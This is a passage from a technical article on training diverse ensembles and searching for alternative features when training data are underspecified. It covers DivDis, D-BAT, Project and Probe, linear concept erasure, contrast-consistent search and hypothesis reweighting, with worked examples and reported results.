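Σᵢ (prediction error of head i) + λ₁ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ D(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

The middle term uses the heads' predictions ŷ on unlabelled target data. It is their mutual information,

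I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))],

where the sum covers every pair of possible predictions, a by head i and b by head j. It is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. The last term keeps each head's overall mix of labels close to an expected mix p(y). Without it, a head could become independent of the others by giving every target input the same label.

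Lee and colleagues point out that rewarding heads directly for disagreeing may not make them rely on different features, because one head could give the opposite of another's answer on every target input while using the same features.

In a two-dimensional test, the training points filled two opposite quarters of a square and the target points filled all four. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads, each limited to a straight boundary. The boundaries spread across the whole range that fits the training data, including the diagonal one that ordinary training tends to find. This is good coverage, but it is easy to get in two dimensions, where the fitting boundaries through the centre span only a quarter turn and 20 of them can lie less than five degrees apart. Similar spacing would take roughly 400 heads in three dimensions and 8,000 in four.

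Lee and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. They removed training images with unusual backgrounds, so all waterbirds appeared on water and all landbirds on land. The unlabelled target images contained all four combinations of bird and background, and they measured accuracy on the worst of the four. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble and 33.4% for their version of the 2021 gradient penalty. Choosing the better member of the ordinary ensemble using labelled target images gave only 36.0%, so the advantage came from how DivDis trained the heads.

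On the collages, two DivDis heads averaged 69.7% and four averaged 73.5%, about the same as eight models with the gradient penalty. Even with one head per tile, the best accuracy on vehicles was 53.4%, barely above chance. But when Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, the results of four DivDis heads hardly changed, while 16 gradient-penalised models found only the digit. Extra pixels add irrelevant directions in which gradients can differ, but they don't affect DivDis's comparison of predictions.

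### Independent rules that mix features

Models can make independent predictions without relying on separate features. In the n-feature example, any set containing an odd number of features gives a rule that outputs yes when an odd number of the features in the set are present. This rule fits the training data because it outputs yes when all n features are present, since the count is then odd, and no when none are, since the count is then zero. There are 2^(n−1) ways to choose an odd number of features, and each gives a different rule.

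Suppose the target inputs are uniformly random patterns. Any two of these odd-parity rules agree on exactly half of the patterns, because some feature belongs to one rule and not the other, and flipping that feature changes whether the rules agree. Each rule also outputs yes half the time, so the two are independent.

| Features | Odd-parity rules | Rules that use one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
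| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 512 | 10 |
| 40 | about 550 billion | 40 |

Any selection of these rules minimizes every term in the DivDis objective. For the collages, four heads could each use a different set of three tiles. They would fit the training data perfectly and have no mutual information, yet none would beat chance on any of the four test sets. A test with two planted features cannot reveal this problem, because the only odd-parity rules are then the features themselves.

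Orthogonal gradients have a similar weakness, since models can have them and still rely on the same features. For example, if each tile is coded as +1 or −1, four models can each add three tiles and subtract the fourth, with a different tile subtracted each time. Every model scores 2 on one class and −2 on the other, so all four fit the data. Their gradients, such as (1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, 1), are orthogonal even though every model uses every tile.

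*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result about out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data unlike the training set. For N target inputs, where N is a suitable number such as a power of two, there are 2N − 1 labellings, none more than 50% accurate, of which any two agree on at most half the inputs. With 1,024 target inputs, an ensemble could therefore have 2,047 members that meet this standard of diversity, with none more accurate than chance.

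These results show what the penalties permit, which may differ from what training produces. Parity is hard for networks to learn, so simplicity bias, usually a nuisance here, should steer the heads toward simpler rules. Benoit and colleagues tested this by training separate networks on the same rule and measuring how often they agreed on new images. With the CIFAR-10 classes split into two groups, two networks agreed on 83% of new images when trained on the true labels, 81% when trained on the rules that DivDis found, and 63% when trained on random labels. So the heads had learned orderly rules, but mostly the wrong ones, since the best head was only 57.3% accurate.

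The network's earlier training made much more difference. In Benoit and colleagues' tests on fully correlated Waterbirds, DivDis reached 25.0% worst-group accuracy with a network that started from random weights, and 70.5% with the same kind of network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It seems that the penalty makes the heads differ and earlier training determines whether they rely on features that people recognise.

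The mix of target images also matters. If 80% of target birds still appear on their usual background, the bird and the background remain related. The correct pair of heads would then have a mutual information of about 0.28 bits, so the penalty would push at least one of them away from its feature. Benoit and colleagues found drops of up to 30 points when the mix didn't suit the penalty. DivDis worked best when half the pairs matched, while a related method that rewards disagreement and trains its models one after another worked best when the target data contained only mismatched pairs. It is hard to check which case applies without already knowing which features are redundant.

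### Too few members or too many

All these methods require choosing the number of models in advance. Teney and colleagues warned in 2021 that if there are too few, one model may mix a reliable feature with a misleading one, and if there are too many, several may each learn a fragment of the rule that people want.

A tank classifier might be meant to combine the hull, turret and gun. If each part alone gives the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote of the three is right 89.6% of the time. But if three models each learn one part, none is right more than 80% of the time, so choosing the best model isn't enough, and the models have to be combined. With 24 models there are almost 17 million possible groups, so trying every group brings back the exponential growth that the small ensemble was meant to avoid. The merging procedure of Teney and colleagues avoids this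 by repeatedly joining two models that score well on labelled data. It does not guarantee the best group, and they report that averaging the models' outputs failed completely on the collages.

Lee and colleagues say that the right number of heads is crucial for DivDis, and that two heads did worse on the collages because the collages have four features. But adding heads doesn't reliably help. Benoit and colleagues tried two to five hypotheses on Waterbirds and on a dataset of household and office objects, and found no meaningful gain from using more than two. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads. Their preliminary explanation is that averaging the penalty over all pairs of heads makes it hard to optimise with more than about eight heads. If so, a different way of combining the pairwise penalties might help, and the failure would be little evidence against larger ensembles in general.

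### What planted features can show

The strongest results so far come from tests with two or four features that the researchers planted. They built target data that separates those features, and in some cases matched the number of ensemble members to the number of features. Such tests can show that a method finds features ordinary training misses, but not that it finds all of them, because the researchers only have test sets for the features they planted.

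This matters less when the target data separate only a few groups of features. The target images in Waterbirds mostly recombine whole birds with whole backgrounds, so two heads can be enough even though each photograph contains hundreds of details. If a hundred features varied independently in the target data, two heads could use at most two of them separately. Without a bias toward the right feature, the chance that those two included it would be 2%.

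Most of these studies also report the accuracy of the best member, chosen using the test labels, a practice called oracle selection. Teney and colleagues defend this as the performance that an ideal selection method could achieve. It is a fair test of whether a collection contains a good model, which is what someone who plans to choose later needs to know. The best member may score well partly by luck, but with 10,240 test collages the best of 1,024 random guessers would score only about 51.6%, so luck does not explain the gains on the harder tiles.

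Oracle selection is less informative about the other uses of an ensemble. The collage average can come from four different models, each good on one test set, and the other members don't affect it. If most of those other members respond to noise, the ensemble may flag nearly every input as ambiguous, and the lowest score among them may be too pessimistic to guide a decision. An evaluation of those uses would have to report how often the members disagree on inputs people consider clear.

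### Disagreement on larger datasets

These methods are hard to scale up because comparing every pair of members takes a lot of computation as ensembles grow (50 members form 1,225 pairs), and because large datasets rarely come with unlabelled images that neatly separate their redundant features. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. Its method compares one random pair of members per batch of images. Instead of unlabelled images, it uses the training images that are currently hardest for the ensemble to classify, and it rewards the two members for disagreeing on them. It trains only the last two layers of each member.

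Rubinstein and colleagues tested the members on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. A single model scored 44.7%. Averaging the predictions of five diversified members gave 48.7%, and averaging 50 gave 53.8%. Ordinary ensembles of the same sizes, with varied training settings, reached 46.5% and 48.5%. But the best individual member among five was no better in the diversified ensembles than in the ordinary one, so the extra diversity offered little to someone who wants to pick out the right hypothesis.

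Forcing members to disagree can also stop them from fitting the training data. When Rubinstein and colleagues tuned one version of their ensemble to detect images of unfamiliar kinds of object, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from about 85% to 82.9%. The version that was best at detecting corrupted images had an accuracy of 1.0%. Its five members gave five different answers to practically every image, including the ordinary ones. It still detected corruption better than the alternatives because its members' scores spread out somewhat more on corrupted images. But since the members didn't fit the training data, their disagreements no longer showed which hypotheses were consistent with it.

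Hard training images may be a poor substitute for target data when features are fully redundant. A collage may be hard because its digit is badly written, but all four tiles still support the same label, so members can disagree about it only if at least one gets the label wrong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports similar trouble. Its first method overcame simplicity bias on the two-tile images of digits and vehicles but did not work on larger tasks. Limiting disagreement to difficult examples then either led to the same solutions as ordinary random ensembles or ran into spurious correlations. The paper concludes that a way to isolate structured subsets of the data is still missing.

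Another option is to create inputs for the members to disagree on. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs each training image with a probability of 30% and trains several heads to label the clean images correctly but disagree on the blurred ones. The disagreement doesn't conflict with the labels, since the heads don't have to classify blurred images correctly. This is a sensible way to train a detector for degraded satellite images. For redundant features, though, what the heads can learn to separate depends on how the images are altered. A blurred collage still pairs the handwritten zero with the car, so training the heads to disagree on it gives no particular reason for one to rely on the digit and another on the car.

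## Searching one at a time for features orthogonal to those already found

Training all the members of an ensemble together requires choosing their number in advance. A sequential search instead trains one model, looks for a second that differs from it, and continues until it finds nothing new.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, search this way among linear features. They start with an image network that is already trained and keep it fixed. The network turns each image into a list of D numbers (1,024, for instance), which we can treat as a point in D-dimensional space. The method has four steps:

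1. Using the labelled training data, find the direction in this space that best predicts the label.
2. Find the best predictor among the directions at right angles to the first.
3. Repeat until there are d directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones.
4. Describe each target image by its d scores, one per direction, and fit a small linear classifier to a few labelled target images.

The published code updates all d directions together, but after each update it removes from each direction the part that lies along earlier ones. Later directions therefore never affect earlier ones. The search also takes little compute. Chen and colleagues completed nearly 30,000 runs within 24 hours on four ordinary processors.

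### A few directions and infinitely many rules

The classifier in step 4 can give the directions any weights. If one direction responds to the digit in a collage and another to the vehicle, the classifier can, for example, use either one alone, weight them equally, or count the digit three times as much as the vehicle. An orthogonal search that has already found the individual features cannot return their equal-weight vote as a separate member, but the classifier can form that vote by combining the members.

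With an adjustable threshold, these combinations also include every subset rule. A rule that requires features 1, 2 and 3 is the same as checking whether those three yes/no features add up to 3. Forty directions, one per feature, therefore cover all 1.1 trillion subset rules on forty features.

However, no weighted vote can express the rule "features 1 and 2, or features 3 and 4". Suppose one could, with weights w₁ to w₄ and threshold T. Then w₁ + w₂ and w₃ + w₄ must each be at least T, so the four weights add up to at least 2T. But w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₄ must each be less than T, so the same four weights add up to less than 2T, which is a contradiction. The rule is monotone and fits the training data in the n-feature example. On forty features, weighted votes can express fewer than 2^1,600 yes/no rules, while there are more than 2^(137 billion) monotone rules. Combining directions therefore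 answers the counting argument only for hypotheses that are linear in the features.

### How many directions to keep

Someone still has to choose the weights, which takes labelled target data. Chen and colleagues bound the extra error of the fitted classifier, compared with the best linear classifier on all D numbers. Leaving out constants and a term that does not depend on d, the bound is

‖(I − Π)w*‖ + √(d/M),

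where w* is the best linear classifier for the target data, Π is the projection onto the d directions found, and M is the number of labelled target examples. The first term is the length of the part of w* that the d directions miss. The second is the cost of estimating d weights from M examples. Four times as many directions need four times as many labels to keep the second term the same. The number of fitting hypotheses does not appear in the bound.

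If someone picked the directions at random, the first term would shrink only in proportion to √(1 − d/D). Halving it would take three quarters of all the directions, or 768 out of 1,024. The search is worthwhile if it finds the important directions sooner.

When the target data resemble the training data, the first direction is close to the best classifier, and more directions only add estimation error. In a simulation with 20 dimensions, one direction was best for unchanged data at every sample size, while all 20 were best for the most severe change. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds where 95% of the training birds appeared on their usual background. One direction was enough to classify target birds on their usual backgrounds, but classifying birds on unusual backgrounds took more. The earliest directions resembled a classifier for the background more than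 one for the bird, although a fairly small set of directions captured both.

Chen and colleagues report improvements of 5–15% over earlier methods, such as fitting a classifier directly to all D numbers, when target labels are scarce. In percentage points, the gains on two larger datasets were at or below the low end of that range. Accuracy on animal photographs rose from 87.1% to 91.2% with one labelled image per class, and from 98.8% to 99.2% with five. Accuracy on satellite images of Africa rose from 24.0% to 28.7% with two labelled images per class. Chen and colleagues also used a separate set of labelled target images to choose d and other settings, so M understates how many labels the method needs.

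The orthogonality requirement seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues dropped it, the directions often all relied on the misleading feature, and the method often failed on severe changes.

### When the first direction uses up the label

There is a simple case in which the search finds one direction and then nothing. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and feature i has the value

xᵢ = sᵢy + eᵢ,

where sᵢ is the strength of the label signal in that feature and eᵢ is Gaussian noise. The noise is independent from feature to feature and has the same standard deviation σ in all of them. A direction v then gives the score

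v · x = y(v · s) + v · e.

The noise in this score has standard deviation σ‖v‖, so the accuracy of v depends only on the ratio (v · s)/(σ‖v‖). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is largest when v is proportional to s, so the first direction found is proportional to s and combines all the features that carry the label. Every later direction must be orthogonal to the first, so v · s = 0 and the score is only noise. Later directions therefore predict the label no better than chance, however many features carry it.

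Chen and colleagues prove the first half of this argument more generally. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ, the first direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₂ − μ₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class averages. With equal, independent noise, this is the direction s.

The directions that remain are exactly the ones the training data leave open. Take two features, each coded +1 or −1, that always equal the label in training. The first direction is x₁ + x₂. The only direction at right angles to it is x₁ − x₂, which is zero on every training input. Now consider the family of rules with the score

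(x₁ + x₂)/2 + t(x₁ − x₂)/2.

Every value of t gives a rule that fits the training data perfectly. Setting t = 1 gives feature 1, t = −1 gives feature 2, and t = 0 gives the equal-weight vote. These rules differ only in how much of x₁ − x₂ they include, but the search assigns no value to that direction because it does not predict the training label.

Collecting more directions anyway can be no better than choosing them at random. Suppose forty features all equal the label in training, and the right rule uses only one of them. The first direction, the equal-weight vote, accounts for 1/40 of the squared length of the right rule. None of the other directions predicts the label, so they are arbitrary, and each accounts for another 1/40 on average. After d directions, the missing part of the right rule has a typical length of √(1 − d/40) times the rule's length, so halving it takes thirty directions.

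A search for the open directions would need a different criterion, such as being constant on the training data but varying on unlabelled target data. The direction x₁ − x₂ meets this criterion when the two features conflict. Adding any multiple of such a direction to the first classifier leaves its training predictions unchanged.

### Noise, sparsity and simplicity bias

When the features have unequal noise, the search continues past the first direction. Suppose two features have equal signal strength 1, but their noise has variance 1 and 4. The first direction then weights them 4 to 1 and is right 86.8% of the time. The direction at right angles to it, −x₁ + 4x₂, is right 64.5% of the time, so the search accepts it as a second member. This member uses feature 2 but also counts feature 1 as evidence for the wrong label, so it is less accurate than feature 2 alone, which is right 69.1% of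 the time.

The number of members found this way depends little on the number of features. If all features have equal signal strength and independent noise, any two with the same noise level get equal weights in every round, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. Forty features with two noise levels therefore give two directions. Correlated noise can also add directions, for example when fog obscures a tank's hull and turret together but not its tracks. But if every pair of features is equally correlated, the search still stops after one direction.

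Sparsity can solve the problem if each member is limited to one feature, because the search then finds the features one after another until it has all of them. This requires each feature to match a single number in the network's list, which it may not. Penalizing the sum of the absolute weights, the usual way to encourage sparsity, isn't enough. When the features are equally strong, all non-negative weights with the same total give the same signal, and spreading the weight evenly gives the least noise, so the blend still scores best.

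Simplicity bias, which hurts ordinary ensembles, can help here. If the first model uses the digit and ignores the vehicle, the vehicle is still available to the second model. A partial preference for the digit is not enough, at least for linear models. Suppose the digit has signal strength 10 and the vehicle has strength 1, both without noise. The smallest weights that fit the labels are in the ratio 10 to 1. The only direction orthogonal to them has weights 1 and −10, so its signal is 10 − 10 = 0. The same training data can therefore yield one ensemble member or two, depending on whether the first model gives the vehicle a little weight or none.

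### Erasing information from a representation

Researchers have developed almost the same search to remove an attribute, such as gender, from a model's representations. *Null It Out* (2020) introduces iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects the data so that this classifier's score is always zero, and trains a new classifier on the projected data. One round is often not enough because several directions can each partly predict the attribute.

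*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated search with a formula. It relies on a condition that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) restates for yes/no attributes: no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the two groups have the same average representation. Equal average representations rule out a better linear predictor because, with a convex loss, replacing every score in a group by the group's average score cannot increase the average loss. When the representations have equal averages, a linear predictor gives both groups the same average score, so the replacement is a single constant that does at least as well as the original predictor.

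Linearly erasing a yes/no attribute therefore requires removing only one direction. In the example with noise variances 1 and 4, iterative projection takes two rounds, but removing the direction from one group's average to the other's, x₁ + x₂, takes one. That leaves only x₁ − x₂, whose average is zero in both groups. This is useful for erasure but not for building an ensemble, because it leaves no signal for a second linear member.

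The number of rounds can also depend on how the same information is written as numbers. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, using two independent Gaussian quantities, S and N, where the label is the sign of S. If the representation is (S, N), the search removes S, finds that N does not predict the label, and stops after one round. The representation (S + N, N) holds the same information, because subtracting the second number from the first recovers S. The best direction is again S, with weights 1 and −1. But the direction orthogonal to it, with weights 1 and 1, gives the score S + 2N, whose sign matches the label about 65% of the time, so the search takes two rounds.

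When Jin and colleagues ran the search with finite data, it accepted one direction in all 20 runs with the original coordinates. It accepted at least two in all 20 runs with each of five altered versions of the coordinates. In recent work on video models, researchers have counted the orthogonal classifiers they can train before accuracy falls to chance, and interpreted tens of them as evidence that the model spreads a physical variable across many dimensions. Jin and colleagues object to this practice.

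They also prove that the count becomes stable if the definition of a right angle changes along with the coordinates. One such definition calls two directions orthogonal when their scores are uncorrelated on the training data. Unfortunately, this makes the failure of the previous example universal for classifiers fitted by ordinary least squares. The first direction w satisfies

Cov(x)w = Cov(x, y).

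The covariance between the first score and any other score v · x is v · Cov(x)w, which equals v · Cov(x, y), the covariance between that other score and the label. So any score uncorrelated with the first is also uncorrelated with the label. A search that requires uncorrelated scores therefore stops after one direction, whatever the distribution of the data. Any further directions that an ordinary orthogonal search finds depend on the choice of coordinates. They may still be useful ensemble members, but their number is not a count of the features in the data.

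Erasure can also remove information needed for other tasks along with the intended attribute. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several findings that linear methods do this, and studies how to keep more of that information. The loss is unavoidable when two features are fully redundant, as in the training collages, where the images with a handwritten zero are exactly the images with a car. Giving the two digit groups the same average therefore also gives the two vehicle groups the same average, and no linear classifier can then use the vehicle to predict the label. Separating the digit from the vehicle would require some images in which they conflict.

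### Many directions that look like truth

The same questions arise when researchers search a language model's internal activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) does this without labels. Each question appears once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and a linear classifier learns to give the two versions probabilities that add up to one and are not both near one half. This objective does not specify truth, so other features can satisfy it. For example, when a prompt includes a character with an opinion, the method sometimes learns to predict that opinion.

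Repeated searches on UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, found 20 directions, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Their average accuracy declined only slightly. The first was right about 92% of the time and the second about 91%. Combinations of these directions often work well too. Including or excluding each direction gives about a million possible combinations, so this looks like the exponential growth of the n-feature example in a real model.

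Yet removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, reduced accuracy to about 50%, even for classifiers trained with labels. These results are compatible. Suppose true statements have the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and false ones (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate is a perfect classifier, so a search that starts with one coordinate can find them all, but a search that starts with their sum finds nothing else. CCS need not find the sum, because any direction that separates the statements well enough satisfies its objective.

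The 20 directions therefore show that the objective does not pick out a unique classifier, which doesn't mean that the model has 20 separate representations of truth. Their accuracy is also less impressive than it seems, because untrained classifiers with random directions did much better than chance.

### Features that are not linear

Right angles have an obvious meaning for linear classifiers but not for networks that use curved boundaries. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, define two features as orthogonal if they are independent once the label is known and together determine the input. They then obtain the second classifier by dividing out the first. With two equally common classes, the rule is

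odds from the second feature = odds from the whole input / odds from the first feature.

If a classifier that uses all the features gives odds of 12 to 1 for a class, and the first feature alone gives 4 to 1, the second feature must have contributed 3 to 1. We can calculate this without identifying the second feature.

The method fails when features are perfectly redundant. The first classifier and the classifier that uses every feature then both give one class zero probability, so the calculation divides zero by zero for that class. Xu and colleagues state that the method needs the two classes to overlap. They also warn that the classifier meant to use every feature may ignore some because of simplicity bias. If it uses only the digit, for example, the division gives even odds on every image, and the vehicle seems to contain no information.

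Linear erasure can leave non-linear information behind. Suppose a score is 1 for 90% of one class and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of the other class and 9 for the rest. Both averages are zero, so the condition behind LEACE holds, but the sign of the score still identifies the right class 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly warns that a score can rank the classes correctly more often than chance even when their averages are equal. The theorem behind LEACE still holds because it concerns convex losses, which penalise the few extreme mistakes so heavily that a constant guess does as well as any linear predictor based on the score.

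The search also has difficulty when the label depends on a combination of features. If the label records whether two bits differ, each bit has the same average in both classes, so a linear search finds nothing. Removing either bit makes the label unpredictable, because the other bit alone is unrelated to it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) aims to remove non-linear information too, by learning a projection that discards a whole subspace. It assumes that this subspace contains all the information about the attribute. But stronger removal leaves less for later members to use. Once feature 1 is gone, no later member can learn "feature 1 and either feature 2 or feature 3", even if that is the rule people want.

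### Disagreeing with earlier models

A sequential search can avoid geometry altogether by asking each new model to make different predictions. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT. They train the first model in the ordinary way. They then train the second to fit the same labels, with an added penalty on each unlabelled target input:

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂],

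where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to yes. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the models disagree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both say yes with probability 0.9, the penalty is about 1.71. If the second model lowers its probability to 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this search finds the other feature in the simplest case. Suppose colour and shape both equal the label in training, the first model uses colour, and the target data contain only inputs on which colour and shape conflict. To disagree with the first model on all of these inputs, the second model must use shape. Shape also fits the training labels, so using it minimises the whole objective. The blended-feature problem does not affect this search in the same way, because the search uses inputs on which the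 features conflict.

In their experiments, they trained two models and reported the one with the higher validation accuracy. On images that joined a digit to a piece of clothing or a vehicle, the clothing or vehicle determined the test label, and the digit was random.

| Images | Ordinary model | D-BAT with unlabelled test images | D-BAT with other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
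| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The results in the last column are encouraging because the unlabelled images there came from other sources. In the vehicle task, those images paired digits with subjects such as frogs and cats, and included no cars or trucks. The smaller gain suggests that disagreement works best on inputs that contain the relevant features in new combinations. On photographs of household and office objects, where the training data had no deliberately added redundancy, accuracy rose only from 50.4% to 51.1%.

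Training for disagreement can also produce a useless second model. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that this happens when it is easier to tell the unlabelled images from the training images than to learn another feature. The second model can then use the same feature as the first and reverse its answer on images unlike the training images. This grue-like rule satisfies the objective perfectly. A smaller penalty weight makes this less likely, but the best weight ranged from 1 to one millionth across their experiments, and finding it requires labelled validation data.

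### Why total disagreement stops at two

For yes/no labels, only two models can disagree with each other on every target input, because any third model must give the same label as one of them. With five models, at most six of the ten pairs can disagree on any input, which happens when the models split three to two.

With two classes, D-BAT's penalty pushes the third model toward uncertainty on any input where the first two disagree. Suppose the first model is certain of yes and the second is certain of no. If the third gives yes a probability p, its penalties against the two earlier models are −log(1 − p) and −log p, and their sum is smallest at p = 1/2. A model that predicts 1/2 on these inputs hardly adds a new hypothesis. With more than two classes, the third model can choose a class that neither of the first two chose.

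Benoit and colleagues measured the accuracy of each successive D-BAT model, and their results fit this account. The Waterbirds row below gives accuracy on the least accurate combination of bird and background, for models trained on data in which the two always matched.

| Dataset | 1st model | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (2 classes) | 33.1% | 57.1% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 44.5% |
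| Household and office objects (65 classes) | 61.2% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% |

On Waterbirds, the third, fourth and fifth models were all worse than the second. With 65 classes, the later models were about as good as the earlier ones, but the best of the five improved on the first by only 1.4 points. With DivDis, going from two heads to five lowered the best head's accuracy from 49.4% to 48.4% on Waterbirds and from 55.9% to 53.1% on the objects. These tests used the second-best starting network for each method to see whether more hypotheses could make up for it, and they could not. But Waterbirds has only two planted features, so there was little left for later models to find.

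### Dependence on the target data and the first model

Even for two models, total disagreement is right only when the features conflict on every target input. If half the target images still join a zero to a car, a second model that disagreed with the first on those images would contradict the training labels. Benoit and colleagues analyze this with points in a square, where the right boundary is vertical and the first model has learned a horizontal one. When the target points all come from the two quarters where these boundaries give opposite labels, D-BAT's second model finds the vertical boundary, while a sequential version of DivDis finds a diagonal one. When the target points fill all four quarters evenly, DivDis finds the vertical boundary, while D-BAT's second model reverses every prediction of the first.

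The mix of target images does not always matter this much. On photographs of faces in which hair colour matched gender throughout training, D-BAT fell only from 84.6% to 82.8% when the target data changed from fully conflicting to evenly mixed, and sequential DivDis rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. Both fell below 75% when hair colour also matched gender in the target data, as expected, because disagreement on such data cannot separate the two attributes.

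A sequential search also depends on where it starts. To show this, Benoit and colleagues chose training images on which three rules agreed: the intended rule, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn, and one that a convolutional network tends to learn. They then built two sets of unlabelled images. In the first set, the intended rule always conflicted with the fully connected network's rule but was unrelated to the convolutional network's. The second set reversed the two networks' roles.

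| Unlabelled images always conflict with | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's preferred rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The convolutional network's preferred rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The labelled training data were the same in all four cases. D-BAT succeeded when its first model learned the rule that the unlabelled images contradicted; otherwise it did little better than chance. Someone who didn't know the intended rule could not tell from the training data which network to start with.

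Training the models simultaneously would remove the dependence on a first model, but Pagliardini and colleagues found this unstable. It also tended to produce two fairly complicated rules and miss the simplest one. They prefer to keep the simplest rule because nobody knows in advance whether it is wrong.

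## When the correct hypothesis must itself be available

Extreme hypotheses can reveal every disagreement among the hypotheses that fit the data, but not which hypothesis is right. Agreement among a handful of trained networks means less than agreement between the extremes. Anyone who acts whenever the networks agree is relying on at least one of them being right about the input.

### Twenty labels for a million rules

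A few labels can sometimes single out one of exponentially many hypotheses. Suppose the owner of the sandwich machine has in mind one of the 1,048,575 subset rules on twenty features. We can make a sandwich that has every feature except the first and ask whether it is acceptable. If the answer is no, the rule requires feature 1; otherwise, it doesn't. After testing nineteen more sandwiches, each missing only one of the other features, we know the whole rule without listing the million rules or training a model for any of them.

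This works because each answer eliminates about half of the remaining rules. No method can guarantee success with fewer than twenty labels, since nineteen yes/no answers have only 524,288 possible combinations. With forty features, forty labels are enough to identify one of 1.1 trillion rules.

We need even fewer labels if we know that the rule requires only a few features. Suppose there are 1,000 features and the rule requires at most three of them, which leaves about 167 million possibilities. Removing the first 500 features together shows whether the rule requires any of them, and we can keep halving the range in this way. We can find the first required feature with ten labels and all three with thirty.

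Badly chosen inputs are much less informative. Only one subset rule accepts a sandwich with only feature 1, so a "no" eliminates just that rule. Asking about all twenty single-feature sandwiches could leave 1,048,555 candidates. Random inputs can also be very inefficient. The rule that requires all twenty features and the rule that requires all except feature 7 differ on one pattern out of 1,048,576, so telling them apart would take about a million random patterns on average.

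The number of labels needed to find the correct rule also depends on the class of rules. There are more than 2^(137 billion) monotone rules on forty features, and k yes/no labels can distinguish at most 2^k rules, so finding the correct one can take more than 137 billion labels.

Even for subset rules, someone must be able to produce inputs that separate the features. This is easy for the collages, where we can swap one tile at a time and need only four labels. It is harder for the strokes of a handwritten zero, because a zero without its upper left curve may not be a digit, and a person may be unable to label it.

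The labels must also be correct. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all twenty are right is only 36%. Asking about each sandwich five times and taking the majority answer raises this to 98% if the errors are independent, but it takes 100 labels.

Finally, the class must contain the right rule. Suppose the owner wants bread and at least one of cheese and ham. Removing only the cheese or only the ham makes no difference, so the method produces a rule that requires only bread. This rule fits all twenty labels but is wrong about a sandwich with neither cheese nor ham.

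### Choosing or mixing trained heads

A few labels can also help someone choose among trained models, such as the heads that DivDis trains to disagree. But they can only choose a rule that some head already follows. Suppose twenty heads each use a different feature, and the right rule requires features 1, 2 and 3. On random patterns, the best heads are right 62.5% of the time. More labels would make us more confident that we had picked one of the best heads, but wouldn't improve its accuracy.

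Hypothesis Reweighting, or HyRe, mixes the heads instead. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, developed it to adapt reward models to particular users. It has four steps:

1. Train one network with K output heads (100 in the reward-model experiments), each of which fits the training data. Add the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each head, which helps to keep the heads different.
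2. Obtain labels for a few target examples, chosen at random or where the heads disagree most.
3. Add up each head's loss on these examples, Lₖ. For classification, this is its number of mistakes.
4. Average the heads' predictions, giving head k the weight

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ).

Each additional mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7. If three heads make 0, 1 and 3 mistakes, their weights are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. In a large ensemble, weight concentrates on the best head more slowly. If one head out of 100 makes no mistakes and the other 99 make three each, that head gets only 17% of the weight.

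A mixture can express a preference that no single head has. If one head rewards accuracy and another rewards brevity, an equal mixture rewards both. But the weights can't be negative, so a mixture's score always lies between the lowest and highest scores of its heads. If every head rewards unnecessary lists, every mixture does too.

HyRe also scores each head separately instead of optimizing the mixture. Suppose a user cares three times as much about accuracy as about brevity. The accuracy head predicts this user's choices better than the brevity head, so with enough labels it receives nearly all the weight, even though a three-to-one mixture would be exactly right. HyRe's mixture is therefore most useful when labels are scarce.

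One of Lee and colleagues' synthetic tests closely resembles the n-feature example. Each training input had five numbers, all positive for one class and all negative for the other. The target inputs mixed positive and negative numbers, and a randomly chosen flat boundary determined their labels. HyRe did better than fine-tuning with few target labels, but fine-tuning did better with more, because it can produce rules that are not mixtures of the existing heads.

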